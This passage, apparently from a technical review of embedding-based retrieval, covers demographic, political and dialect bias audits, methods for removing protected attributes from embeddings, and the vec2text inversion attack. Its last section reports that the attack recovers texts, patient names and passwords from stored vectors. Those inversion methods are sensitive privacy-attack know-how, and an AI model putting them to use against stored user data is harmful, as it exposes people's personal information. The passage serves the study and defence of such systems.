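Here $D_n(p)$ is the set of top $n$ résumés for posting $p$, and $d'$ is résumé $d$ with the new name. If two of the top five résumés would have dropped out under another name, exclusion is 0.4. When the new name signalled a different gender or race, an average of 46% of the top five dropped out.

Much of what looks like severe discrimination here is general instability. Résumés were excluded about as often when the new name came from the same group, such as when one white woman's name replaced another's. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of résumés out of the top five. Without these control edits, an auditor would have blamed gender and race for changes that almost any edit can cause.

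The direction of the change is better evidence of discrimination, because general instability should push résumés out about equally often in both directions. With Mistral's model, 63% of the top five résumés dropped out when men's names became women's, compared with 28% when women's names became men's. The other three models were more likely to drop a résumé when a woman's name became a man's, so which group loses depends on the model an employer uses.

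Changing a name also changes the spelling, so the encoder may split it into different tokens. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) tested several kinds of edits to professional profiles, using a modified setup of ColBERTv2, a retriever that keeps one vector per token. Swapping one name for another changed a profile's score by 11% on average. Replacing the name with an invented string changed it by 14%, and changing a numeral changed it by 1.5%.

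Kong also tried to predict how much each name changes the part of the score that comes from small words in the query, such as "who" and "is". The race and gender associated with the name explained 11% of the variation between names, short letter sequences explained 13%, and both together explained 19%. Spelling and social association are correlated in real names, so we can't separate their effects using these figures. An auditor who swaps names needs to use many names per group, and to swap names within groups as well as between them.

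### Political lean in news searches

Names are only one signal of identity, and people also reveal themselves in how they phrase a query. Tang and colleagues tested this with five dense retrievers and BM25. They used a collection of about 17,000 articles from AllSides, a site that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. They kept only stories with equal numbers of left and right articles, so that the collection itself wouldn't favour either side. The paired test had four steps:

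1. Take the centrist article on a story, and have a language model list the angles it covers, such as economics or fairness. The team did this for 1,000 stories.
2. For each angle, have the model write one left-leaning and one right-leaning query. This produced 3,723 pairs.
3. Hide the centrist article and retrieve the top ten articles for each query. The lean of a list is the number of right articles minus the number of left articles, divided by ten.
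4. Subtract the left query's lean from the right query's. A positive gap means that results tilt towards the side of whoever is asking.

The team counted only pairs in which both queries retrieved another article about the story. Keeping the angle the same matters because otherwise a left-leaning person might ask about fairness and a right-leaning person about cost, and the gap would reflect the choice of subject.

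Queries written by a language model may not resemble what people type, so Tang and colleagues also collected post titles from two Reddit forums, one for questions to liberals and one for questions to conservatives. Two language models guessed each asker's politics from the body of the post, without seeing the title. When the models agreed, the team used the title as a query, which gave 1,327 liberal and 1,225 conservative queries. But liberals and conservatives ask about different subjects, so a gap in results between the two groups may come from the subject rather than the asker's politics, a problem the paired test avoids.

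| Retriever | Lean gap, written pairs | Lean gap, Reddit questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.136 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.195 |

All twelve gaps are statistically significant, but those for the written pairs are small. Replacing one left article in the top ten with a right one changes the lean by 0.2. OpenAI's gap of 0.045 is equivalent to one such replacement in every four or five pairs, and the smallest gaps are equivalent to one in every nine pairs.

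The Reddit gaps look larger mainly because Tang and colleagues measured them differently. Most articles retrieved for these questions were off topic, so the team computed the lean only over articles that two language models judged relevant. Lists with any relevant articles typically had just two, so replacing one changes the lean by 1. Over the full top ten, the dense retrievers' gaps were 0.020 to 0.056, about the same as for the written pairs. BM25's gap over the full top ten was 0.009, indistinguishable from zero, because it retrieved mostly off-topic articles, but it had the largest gap when only the few relevant ones were counted.

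The written pairs also don't keep the information need quite the same. In one pair about a proposed minimum wage of $10.10, the left-leaning query is about how the proposal would help low-income workers, and the right-leaning one is about how it would hurt jobs and small businesses. An article about job losses is a better answer to the second query, so part of the gap may come from the retriever finding what each person asked for.

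### Dialect in health questions

Holding the user's need fixed is easier for dialect, since a question can keep its meaning when its grammar and spelling change. Tang and colleagues took 4,999 patients' questions in mainstream English from an online medical service and used software to rewrite each one three times with features of African American Language. The right answer to every version was the doctor's original reply, which the retriever had to find among 112,165 replies. For the test on naturally written questions, a classifier picked out 647 with features of African American Language, which the team compared with 659 in mainstream English.

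The first two columns of numbers show how much lower MRR was for African American Language. The last column shows how much MRR rose when a language model translated the 647 real questions into mainstream English.

| Retriever | Gap, rewritten questions | Gap, real questions | Gain from translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 (not significant) | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 (not significant) |
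| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 (not significant) |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

As in the earlier MRR example, a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to one right answer in ten dropping from first to second place. The rewriting software probably inflates the gaps in the first column, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. It garbled some words and sometimes changed "I" to "she". One patient's question, for example, began "Hi She have a problem with for me gum". Errors like these would make the answer harder to find in any dialect.

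For five of the six retrievers, the gap is larger on real questions, but those came from different patients with different complaints. Translation helps to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of what people asked about, because the patient and the right answer stay the same. It made no detectable difference for the Qwen, Octen and OpenAI models, so most of their gap on real questions seems to come from what people asked about. Tang and colleagues put the penalty for natural dialect in these models at no more than 0.015, though translation may also have lost medical details, which would hide some of its benefit. The evidence for a dialect effect is strongest for BGE, Nemotron and BM25, where adding dialect features worsened results and removing them improved results.

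### Is it only the words?

Left-leaning and right-leaning people use different words, and on the written pairs BM25, which only matches words, had a lean gap almost as large as OpenAI's. Tang and colleagues therefore tried to subtract the effect of vocabulary. They gave each word a score for how much more one group uses it than the other, and added up the scores in each query. Then they fitted a line to the pairs:

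$$\Delta = \alpha + \beta\,(\mathrm{lex}_1 - \mathrm{lex}_2) + \varepsilon$$

$\Delta$ is the gap for a pair, and $\mathrm{lex}_1$ and $\mathrm{lex}_2$ are the two queries' vocabulary scores. The intercept $\alpha$ estimates the gap that would remain if the two scores were equal. For the written political pairs, $\alpha$ was between 0.018 and 0.038, and for the rewritten health questions it was between 0.021 and 0.047. All the values are significant, and most are close to the original gaps.

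The control made more difference on Reddit questions. Over the full top 20, BGE's lean gap fell from 0.024 to 0.007 and Qwen's from 0.028 to 0.015, and neither remaining gap is distinguishable from zero. The other three dense retrievers still had significant gaps of 0.022 to 0.036. The control didn't work on the real health questions, because the words that best separated the two groups included "she", "periods" and "baby", which reflect both who was asking and what they were asking about.

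A gap that survives this control is weaker evidence than it seems. Words must account for all of BM25's 0.043 gap on the written pairs, but the control removed only 0.005 of it. A single total per query evidently misses much of how particular words match particular articles, and the same could be true for the dense retrievers.

The team also trained linear probes on the query vectors of the four dense retrievers with public weights. The F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds, was about 85% for political lean and 99% for dialect. At most layers, the vectors revealed more than the words alone did. But the dialect probe had to distinguish original questions from rewritten ones, so errors by the rewriting software may have made its task easier.

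### Where gender enters a retriever's score

We can test more directly how a retriever uses an attribute by altering its internal calculations and seeing whether the score changes. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff did this for gender in five small retrievers in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026). Their data came from *Grep-BiasIR* (2022), which contains 118 queries that don't mention gender, such as "career opportunities nurse". Each query comes with one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document has a male, a female and a neutral version. For example, one document describes nursing as a great career choice for men, for women or for "you", depending on the version.

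This test is also paired, but it changes the document and keeps the query the same. Many documents scored about the same in their neutral, male and female versions. Where the scores differed, the neutral version tended to score highest, and the male version tended to score higher than the female one.

To find out where these differences arise, Chen and colleagues used the layered structure of a transformer. Each token has a running vector, and every layer adds something to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, small components that each copy information from some tokens to others. Activation patching tests one component at a time:

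1. Run the model on the lower-scoring version of a document and record the score.
2. Run it on the higher-scoring version and save all the internal values.
3. Run it on the lower-scoring version again, but replace one internal value with the saved one, and see how far the score rises.

If $s_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{high}}$ are the two original scores and $s_{\mathrm{patched}}$ is the score after the replacement, the patching effect is

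$$\mathrm{PE} = \frac{s_{\mathrm{patched}} - s_{\mathrm{low}}}{\sqrt{1 + (s_{\mathrm{high}} - s_{\mathrm{low}})^2}}$$

If the two versions score 90 and 93, and the replacement raises 90 to 92, the effect is 2 / √(3² + 1) = 0.63, so this component accounts for much of the difference. The 1 under the root keeps tiny differences from dominating the average. If the two scores differ by only 0.1, a replacement that closes the whole gap has an effect of about 0.1.

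Replacing the vector of a gendered word had an effect even before the first layer, so the difference is already present in the vectors the model looks up for "women" or "men". In the models that use the vector at one fixed position as the document vector, attention in the later layers moves the gender signal from the gendered words to that position. In the models that average all token vectors, the signal can stay at the gendered words because the average includes them.

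Activation patching shows that a component matters, but not which later components it works through. Path patching adds a fourth run to find this out. In the third run, the tester replaces the value of one component, the sender, and saves the resulting value of a later component, the receiver. In the fourth run, the tester replaces only the receiver's value, using the saved one. Any change in the score must then come from the sender's effect on the receiver. Chen and colleagues began at the final layer and worked backwards.

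In the three models built on DistilBERT, a six-layer transformer, the same five heads stood out. The two in the last layer had the strongest effects, and the three in the layer before had weaker ones. These models probably share a pretrained starting point, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated models would be. BERT, a larger model, also had a few such heads in its last layers, but in MiniLM, the smallest model, the effect was spread over more heads.

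When the team replaced these heads' outputs with their average values, the score differences shrank, most of all between male and female versions. The largest differences between neutral and gendered versions did not shrink. In those cases, the query usually contained the neutral word, as in "when is a partner too tall?", so the neutral document scored higher because it shared that word. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads carry gender together with word matching. The encoder processes each document without the query, so a head can't compare the document's words with the query's. It probably passes on the words that are central to the document, which can include "women".

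The team then tried to steer the scores. They computed the average difference between the internal values for male and female versions, multiplied it by a number between −5 and 5, and added it to the model's values. When they added it to the vectors of gendered words, the score differences shrank towards zero whichever sign they used, possibly because they had only added noise. When they added it to the attention heads in the last layer, they could make either the female or the male version score higher by changing the sign. Steering at the heads therefore gives more control, but it may also disturb word matching. The team did not report how steering affected search quality.

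### A preference for machine-written text

The way a document is written can also change its rank, regardless of who is searching. To test this, researchers have a language model rewrite human-written passages without changing their meaning, then put both versions in one collection. Huang, Bi and colleagues ran this test on 13 retrievers and 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026). They subtracted the machine-written share of the top five passages from the human-written share, giving higher ranks more weight. The result is −1 if all five are machine-written and 1 if all are human-written.

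Five of the retrievers were trained on passages labelled as relevant to particular queries. Their figures were negative on every dataset, though not always significantly, and reached −0.34. The other eight, which were general-purpose or trained without such labels, showed no common preference. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that word-matching methods also vary in which source they rank higher.

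The preference for LLM-generated text therefore seems to arise when a retriever learns from relevance labels. Huang and colleagues tested this by taking three retrievers trained without labels and training them further on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with labelled passages. On questions typed into Google, the retriever Contriever went from 0.186, a preference for human text, to −0.038, a slight preference for LLM-generated text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reports the same reversal, based on scoring the two sources separately. On scientific claims, Contriever's NDCG@1 for human text was 20% higher than for LLM-generated text before the training and 26% lower after it, as a percentage of the two scores' average.

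After training on MS MARCO, seven of eight combinations of model and dataset favoured machine text, but some had favoured it even more strongly before the training. Several of the retrained models had also become much worse at search, so their preferences are weak evidence about working retrievers. The choice of training text had a clearer effect on Contriever. Its score was 96% higher for human text after training on human-written passages about the same subjects as the Google questions, but 50% lower for human text after training on machine rewrites of those passages. A retriever trained on today's web, with its growing share of machine-written pages, could also shift towards favouring machine text.

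Huang and colleagues suggest a reason why labels have this effect. In MS MARCO, the passages labelled relevant are on average more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to recognise relevant passages partly by these traits will score machine text higher. To test this, the team trained retrievers with different kinds of wrong answers. When the wrong answers were passages labelled relevant to other queries, the traits couldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the average preference was only −0.023. It was −0.109 when the wrong answers came from the rest of the collection and resembled the right ones. The retrievers with the smaller preference also gave worse search results.

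Researchers disagree about whether predictability alone explains the preference. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that low perplexity causes higher scores. They had a language model rewrite passages with different amounts of randomness. More randomness raises perplexity while mostly preserving the meaning. As average perplexity rose, the average score from one retriever fell, with a correlation stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets.

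They also estimated the effect by regression, first predicting a passage's perplexity from its source, human or machine, and then predicting its score from that predicted perplexity. The estimated effect was negative and significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. But with only two sources, this method amounts to dividing the score gap between them by their perplexity gap. It attributes the whole score gap to perplexity, which is right only if rewriting changes nothing else that affects the score. Huang and colleagues found that rewriting also changes how rare a passage's words are, and often its length.

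Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, which counts against perplexity affecting the score. The finding is not conclusive, because most of the variation in scores probably comes from whether a passage is on topic, and this could hide an effect of perplexity between two passages with the same content.

Xion and Nejdl compared such passages and found that the version with lower perplexity received the higher score near 50% of the time, which is chance. For Contriever on scientific claims, the rate was 42% before training on MS MARCO and 46% after. They measured perplexity by attaching BERT's original word-prediction layer to the retriever's own encoder. That layer wasn't trained for the altered encoder, so the measurements may be noisy, which would pull the rate towards 50%. Perplexity may still play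 some part, but the evidence for the role of relevance labels is better. An auditor should therefore repeat this test whenever a retriever gets new training.

### When a difference is legitimate

Sometimes people want results that depend on an attribute. For queries about pregnancy or ovarian cancer, Chen and colleagues consider it appropriate to rank documents about women higher. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that removing gender information from a retriever made it worse at serving such queries. Tang and colleagues add that a person's background can call for different medical documents, since conditions such as sickle cell disease are more common in some groups. The builders of a RAG system might also want a retriever that is biased in one direction, to offset an opposite bias in the language model.

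Tang and colleagues see harm when results systematically confirm a person's politics, or when someone gets worse answers because of their dialect, but they don't object to personalization as such. The paired health test fits this distinction because the same doctor's reply is right for both versions of a question, so ranking it lower for one version can't be tailoring.

The political test can't make this distinction on its own, because the lean gap is the same whether people wanted commentary from their own side or a balanced account of a story. Someone has to decide which kinds of query should return the same results for everyone, and how large a difference is acceptable. *Grep-BiasIR* makes the first decision for gender by choosing queries where gender should be irrelevant. Chen and colleagues leave the second to a wider discussion among researchers, practitioners and regulators. An auditor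 should make both decisions before running the test, because it is easy to call a gap personalization after seeing it.

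## Removing an attribute and checking that it is gone

If an audit finds that embeddings reveal an attribute, or that the attribute skews results in a way nobody can justify, the builders can try to remove that attribute. Iterative nullspace projection does this by editing finished embeddings. Builders who control the training can instead train the encoder not to encode the attribute. Either way, someone has to check that the attribute is gone, and several common checks are too easy to pass.

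### Training an encoder against an adversary

Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, tried this on a recommender called MultVAE. Its encoder $f$ takes a list $x$ with a 1 for every film a user has rated and a 0 for every other film, and compresses it into a short vector $z$. A decoder $g$ reconstructs the list from $z$, and the films it scores highly become recommendations. The team added a second network, the adversary $h$, which predicts the user's gender $y$ from $z$. The combined objective is

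$$\min_{f,g}\;\max_{h}\;\; L_{\mathrm{rec}}(x) - L_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)$$

$L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is low when the decoder reconstructs the list well, and $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is low when the adversary predicts gender well. Training therefore adjusts the adversary to lower $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and the encoder to raise it.

Networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight affects the loss. The adversary's gradient would normally pass back through $z$ to the encoder and train it to make gender easier to predict. A gradient reversal layer between the two multiplies this gradient by $-\lambda$. The adversary still learns as usual, but the encoder's weights are updated to make gender harder to predict. In effect, the encoder minimises $L_{\mathrm{rec}} - \lambda L_{\mathrm{adv}}$, so a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on removing gender relative to making good recommendations.

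### Why the audit needs a new attacker

If the adversary does no better than chance when training ends, that is only weak evidence that gender is gone from the vectors. The encoder has only learned to defeat that one network, whose input changed at every training step. Ganhör and colleagues therefore froze the finished model and trained a new attacker on its vectors. The new attacker consistently had a higher balanced accuracy than the adversary across the values of $\lambda$ they tried.

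| Data | Model | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens 1M | MultVAE, best round | 0.707 | 0.621 |
| MovieLens 1M | MultVAE, last round | 0.693 | 0.591 |
| MovieLens 1M | With adversary | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| Music listening | MultVAE, best round | 0.717 | 0.211 |
| Music listening | MultVAE, last round | 0.717 | 0.206 |
| Music listening | With adversary | 0.609 | 0.206 |

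Adversarial training made gender much harder to infer, but the attacker still did better than chance. Recommendations also got slightly worse, though this may be due to overfitting rather than the adversary. The team kept the version on which the adversary did worst, which usually came from the last rounds of training, when overfitting had already lowered NDCG. An ordinary MultVAE from the last round has about the same NDCG. Developers who need such a late version still get somewhat worse recommendations than they would from the best ordinary model.

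### Removing gender and age together

Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, gave the same recommender one adversary for gender and another for age, each with its own $\lambda$, and summed their losses. On MovieLens, removing age alone barely changed the attacker's balanced accuracy on gender, which went from 0.698 to 0.693. Removing both attributes lowered that accuracy to 0.571 and raised the attacker's average error on age from about 8.7 to 10.1 years, while NDCG@10 fell from 0.627 to 0.612. Removing gender alone lowered the accuracy on gender to 0.591, but the difference from 0.571 is well within the variation between test splits.

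An error in years, like accuracy, can only be judged against a baseline. The ages in MovieLens have a standard deviation of 12.9 years. If they followed a bell curve, guessing the average age for every user would be off by about 10.3 years on average, so little information about age may have remained for the attacker to recover. On the music data, removing both attributes lowered the balanced accuracy for gender from 0.670 to 0.528 but hardly changed the error on age.

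Yu, Fang and colleagues (*LEGO*, 2025) argue that several adversaries can push the encoder in conflicting directions, and that removing attributes one after another can bring back those removed earlier. Their method makes a separate copy of the user embeddings for each attribute, removes that attribute from its copy, and learns a weighted sum of the copies. To protect another attribute later, a platform can prepare one more copy and relearn the weights without retraining the recommender. Each copy may still reveal the other attributes, so an auditor has to test the final sum for all of them.

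### Making the groups' embeddings match

The defence that Feng and colleagues call RAID doesn't use an adversary. It aims to give every group the same distribution of user embeddings. If women's vectors were spread through the space exactly as men's are, no classifier of any kind could do better than guessing. RAID's loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{rec}} + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{K} W_2^2(P_i, P^*)$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution of embeddings in group $i$, $P^*$ is a common target, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the defence. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Training starts with $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ alone. Once the recommender works reasonably well, RAID computes a target between the groups, pulls each group towards it, and recomputes the target at intervals.

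RAID penalises compact targets, because users whose vectors all end up in one spot would be safe from attack but would also all get the same recommendations. It also places the target closer to larger groups to protect average recommendation quality, so the vectors of smaller groups move further. Recommendations for the smaller groups could therefore suffer more, and an auditor should measure quality for each group separately.

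Feng and colleagues compared RAID with adversarial training on three recommenders. The table shows the balanced accuracy of a new attacker that predicts gender:

| Data | Recommender | No defence | Adversarial training | RAID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens 1M | DMF | 0.749 | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| MovieLens 1M | NCF | 0.749 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| MovieLens 1M | LightGCN | 0.702 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
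| Last.fm-360K | DMF | 0.712 | 0.505 | 0.486 |
| Last.fm-360K | NCF | 0.716 | 0.982 | 0.500 |
| Last.fm-360K | LightGCN | 0.731 | 0.779 | 0.644 |

RAID reduced attribute prediction to chance in most cases, but not with LightGCN on the larger music dataset, Last.fm-360K. It also left some information about age in two of the three recommenders on that dataset. Across all tests, it lowered NDCG by 6.0% on average, compared with 14.8% for adversarial training.

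In one case, adversarial training made gender almost perfectly readable (0.982). Training may have raised the adversary's loss by making its predictions wrong instead of uncertain, which requires vectors that separate men and women very clearly. A test that used only the original adversary could have missed that gender was readable.

Feng and colleagues also tried eight other kinds of classifier on MovieLens, and these scored between 0.41 and 0.53 for gender after RAID. A score of 0.41 isn't safer than 0.50, because an attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.59. But the low score may be a product of the test. If RAID aligned the groups over all users, and the women in the attacker's training set happened to lie slightly to one side of the men, the women in the test set would have to lie slightly to the other side. Testing on users who joined after the defence was trained would avoid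 this.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) presents a formula that edits finished vectors in one step. It relies on a proof that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. The edit is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all vectors, $W$ rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that make the group averages equal, this one changes the vectors least. For two groups it removes a single direction, while iterative nullspace projection may remove dozens. But a nonlinear attacker may still read the attribute. In the earlier example of women's vectors in two clusters on either side of the men's, both groups can have the same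 average, so LEACE would change nothing.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with four image encoders and 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, a linear probe tested on the same data used to fit LEACE had an AUC of exactly 0.5. The formula guarantees this result, so it is not evidence that the attribute is gone. On new faces, linear probes reached AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Linear erasure may be enough for a retriever that only computes dot products, but it gives little protection if someone steals the vectors.

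Retraining a classifier on the edited vectors can also bring back unequal treatment. In *LEACE*'s test on biographies, a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT vectors. The measure of bias was the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession. Erasing gender from the vectors reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap again, to 0.158. An auditor should therefore repeat the test whenever the builders retrain a component that uses the vectors.

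*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes a nonlinear method that looks for a projection after which the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. Removing more dimensions hides the attribute better but also loses more of the other content. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that linear methods usually have proofs that cover too little, while stronger nonlinear methods have few guarantees. It proposes a nonlinear method whose guarantees hold under stated conditions. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can protect against every nonlinear attacker without damaging the vectors, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated.

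### Gone overall, but still there within a group

As with iterative nullspace projection, an attribute that is hidden across a whole collection may still be readable within a subgroup. This is sometimes unavoidable, as He and colleagues prove. In their main example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

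Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, whether or not there is a tube, and that this gives an average of 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. LEACE has to make these two averages equal. If the diagnoses are still to differ by 1 point, images with a tube must score 0.77 lower than images without one *within each diagnosis*. Removing the overall difference therefore makes the score depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, which it did not do before.

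The experiment confirmed this. Within each diagnosis, attackers who saw only the edited vectors still detected tubes with an average AUC of 0.77. Across all diagnoses, the AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.89 from the diagnosis alone, which made it look as if the vectors revealed nothing more than the diagnosis. Another removal method, proposed for medical embeddings, made tubes easier to detect within diagnoses than they had been in the original vectors.

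LEACE also lowered a linear probe's AUC for the collapsed lung itself from 0.91 to 0.73. A variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis kept the AUC at 0.87, with about the same leakage within diagnoses. An auditor should therefore also probe within groups of similar documents, such as the biographies of people in one profession.

### Offsetting bias instead of removing it

A neutral encoder doesn't make a RAG system neutral if the language model has a slant of its own. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied this with questions that have correct answers of either gender, such as one asking for a famous athlete. They scored each answer 1 if it named a woman and −1 if it named a man, and averaged the scores. They scored the top retrieved document in the same way, and used a similar scale for political questions, with −1 for liberal and 1 for conservative.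 The results roughly followed a line:

$$R = s\,E + L + \varepsilon$$

$R$ is the bias of the whole system, $E$ is the bias of the retrieved documents, and $L$ is the bias of the language model when it answers without documents. The sensitivity $s$ measures how strongly the documents affect the answers, and $\varepsilon$ covers other influences, such as irrelevant documents. $E$ includes the collection's bias, since an encoder can only retrieve documents that are in the collection. In a separate test on a small collection, the system's bias also rose linearly with the collection's bias, except when the encoder was heavily skewed.

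To make $R$ zero, $E$ must equal $-(L+\varepsilon)/s$, so if the language model favours men, the encoder must favour women. With the original encoder ($E$ = −0.25), the system built on Llama 405B, the largest model tested, had a bias of −0.64, or about 18 women for every 82 men. The system's bias reached zero when the encoder's bias was about 0.32. A straight line between these two points gives a system bias of about −0.36 with a neutral encoder, so a neutral encoder would have removed less than half of the bias.

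Kim and colleagues trained versions of a small encoder to treat documents about women as right answers and documents about men as wrong ones. They limited the training, for example by changing only the last few layers. On standard search tests, the versions that balanced gender had an NDCG@1 of 0.519 to 0.528, compared with 0.526 for the original encoder. Moving query vectors towards the word "female" also changed the bias, but lowered NDCG@1 to 0.42 or less.

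The remedy has to fit the language model. For political questions, the encoder that balanced Llama 8B had a bias of 0.40, compared with 0.04 for Llama 405B and −0.22 for Gemma 27B. A company that switched models and kept its encoder could therefore create a new slant. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different task or prompt could also change a model's sensitivity to the encoder's bias. They offer no way to choose the encoder in advance, so builders would have to test candidates with their own model, collection and typical questions. Qwen 2 7B had such a strong political slant and such low sensitivity that no encoder they tried could balance it.

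The study also corrects one bias at a time, between two groups. The average bias could be zero even if a system always named men as athletes and women as singers. The political scores are less certain because a language model judged the documents' leanings, and it agreed with human judges only 60% of the time, though the humans agreed with each other just 64% of the time.

A skewed encoder also affects people who see the documents directly. If a search page used the encoder that balances Llama 405B, about two thirds of its top results for these questions would be about women. The training also rewards the encoder for telling women from men, so it may make gender easier to read from the vectors and increase the risk of a leak.

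## Recovering texts and identities from stored vectors

Removing gender from an embedding does little for privacy if someone can recover the original sentence from it. Tests have shown that personal information can be recovered from the vectors of many short texts, and of films and books that appear in public catalogues. Many companies, however, assume that nobody can read personal information from a database of vectors. For example, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted search services that receive only vectors from their customers, not the texts. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) mentions organisations that may keep only embeddings in order to hold less personal data.

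### Guess, embed, compare, revise

Researchers call the reconstruction of a text from its embedding inversion. Nobody can simply run an encoder backwards, so an attacker looks for the text $\hat{x}$ whose embedding is most similar to the stolen vector $e$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder. If the cosine reaches exactly 1, the attacker has almost certainly found the original, because different texts rarely share a vector. There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so Morris and colleagues trained language models to propose good candidates. Their method, vec2text, works in a loop:

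1. One model guesses a text from the stolen vector.
2. The encoder computes the guess's embedding.
3. A second model compares the two vectors and revises the guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times in the main tests.

One test sentence gave the date and place of birth of the German artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name and month but the wrong day, year and town. Its cosine similarity with the target was 0.85. The fourth guess matched the sentence exactly.

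The most thorough version of vec2text, which keeps several candidates in each round, exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages (roughly two dozen words) from embeddings made by GTR-base, an encoder anyone can download. The first guess alone was almost never exactly right. For text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI encoder of the time, vec2text exactly recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens. The longer reconstructions still shared most of their words with the originals.

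Morris and colleagues also tested hospital notes in which other researchers had inserted invented patient names. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only those containing a name. Vec2text recovered 26% of these notes exactly and 89% of the full names. It changed one name from "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson", which someone who knew the patients might still recognise.

### What a reproduction confirmed

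In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests with the original team's published attack models. They recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages (originally 92%) and 8.1% of the 81-token passages (originally 8.0%). But on several datasets unlike the training data, their reconstructions were clearly worse than the original study had reported.

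A later team couldn't check the 60.9% figure because the original team hadn't released the model trained on 32-token texts for OpenAI's encoder. The model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token passages. Both published models worked best on texts about as long as their training texts. An auditor who runs a published attack model on texts of another length could therefore get a low score and wrongly conclude that the vectors are safe.

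Seputis and colleagues also tested passwords from a 2015 leak, such as "lamborghin1". The same model recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from OpenAI vectors, although nobody had trained it on passwords. Embeddings can therefore preserve spelling as well as meaning. The model for GTR-base recovered none, and the reason is unclear.

### A test of commercial encoders

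Elaasar and Lopes tested two commercial encoders, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained a vec2text attack for each encoder and tried it on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Texts | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
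| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The instructions are prompts that people might give a chatbot, not clinical records. Elaasar and Lopes picked out the health-related ones with keywords such as "patient" and "symptom". Many may follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete from patterns in its training data. The study didn't measure how much text the attack could recover without the right vector. But an exact match also requires the right illness, which the attack would usually need the vector to find.

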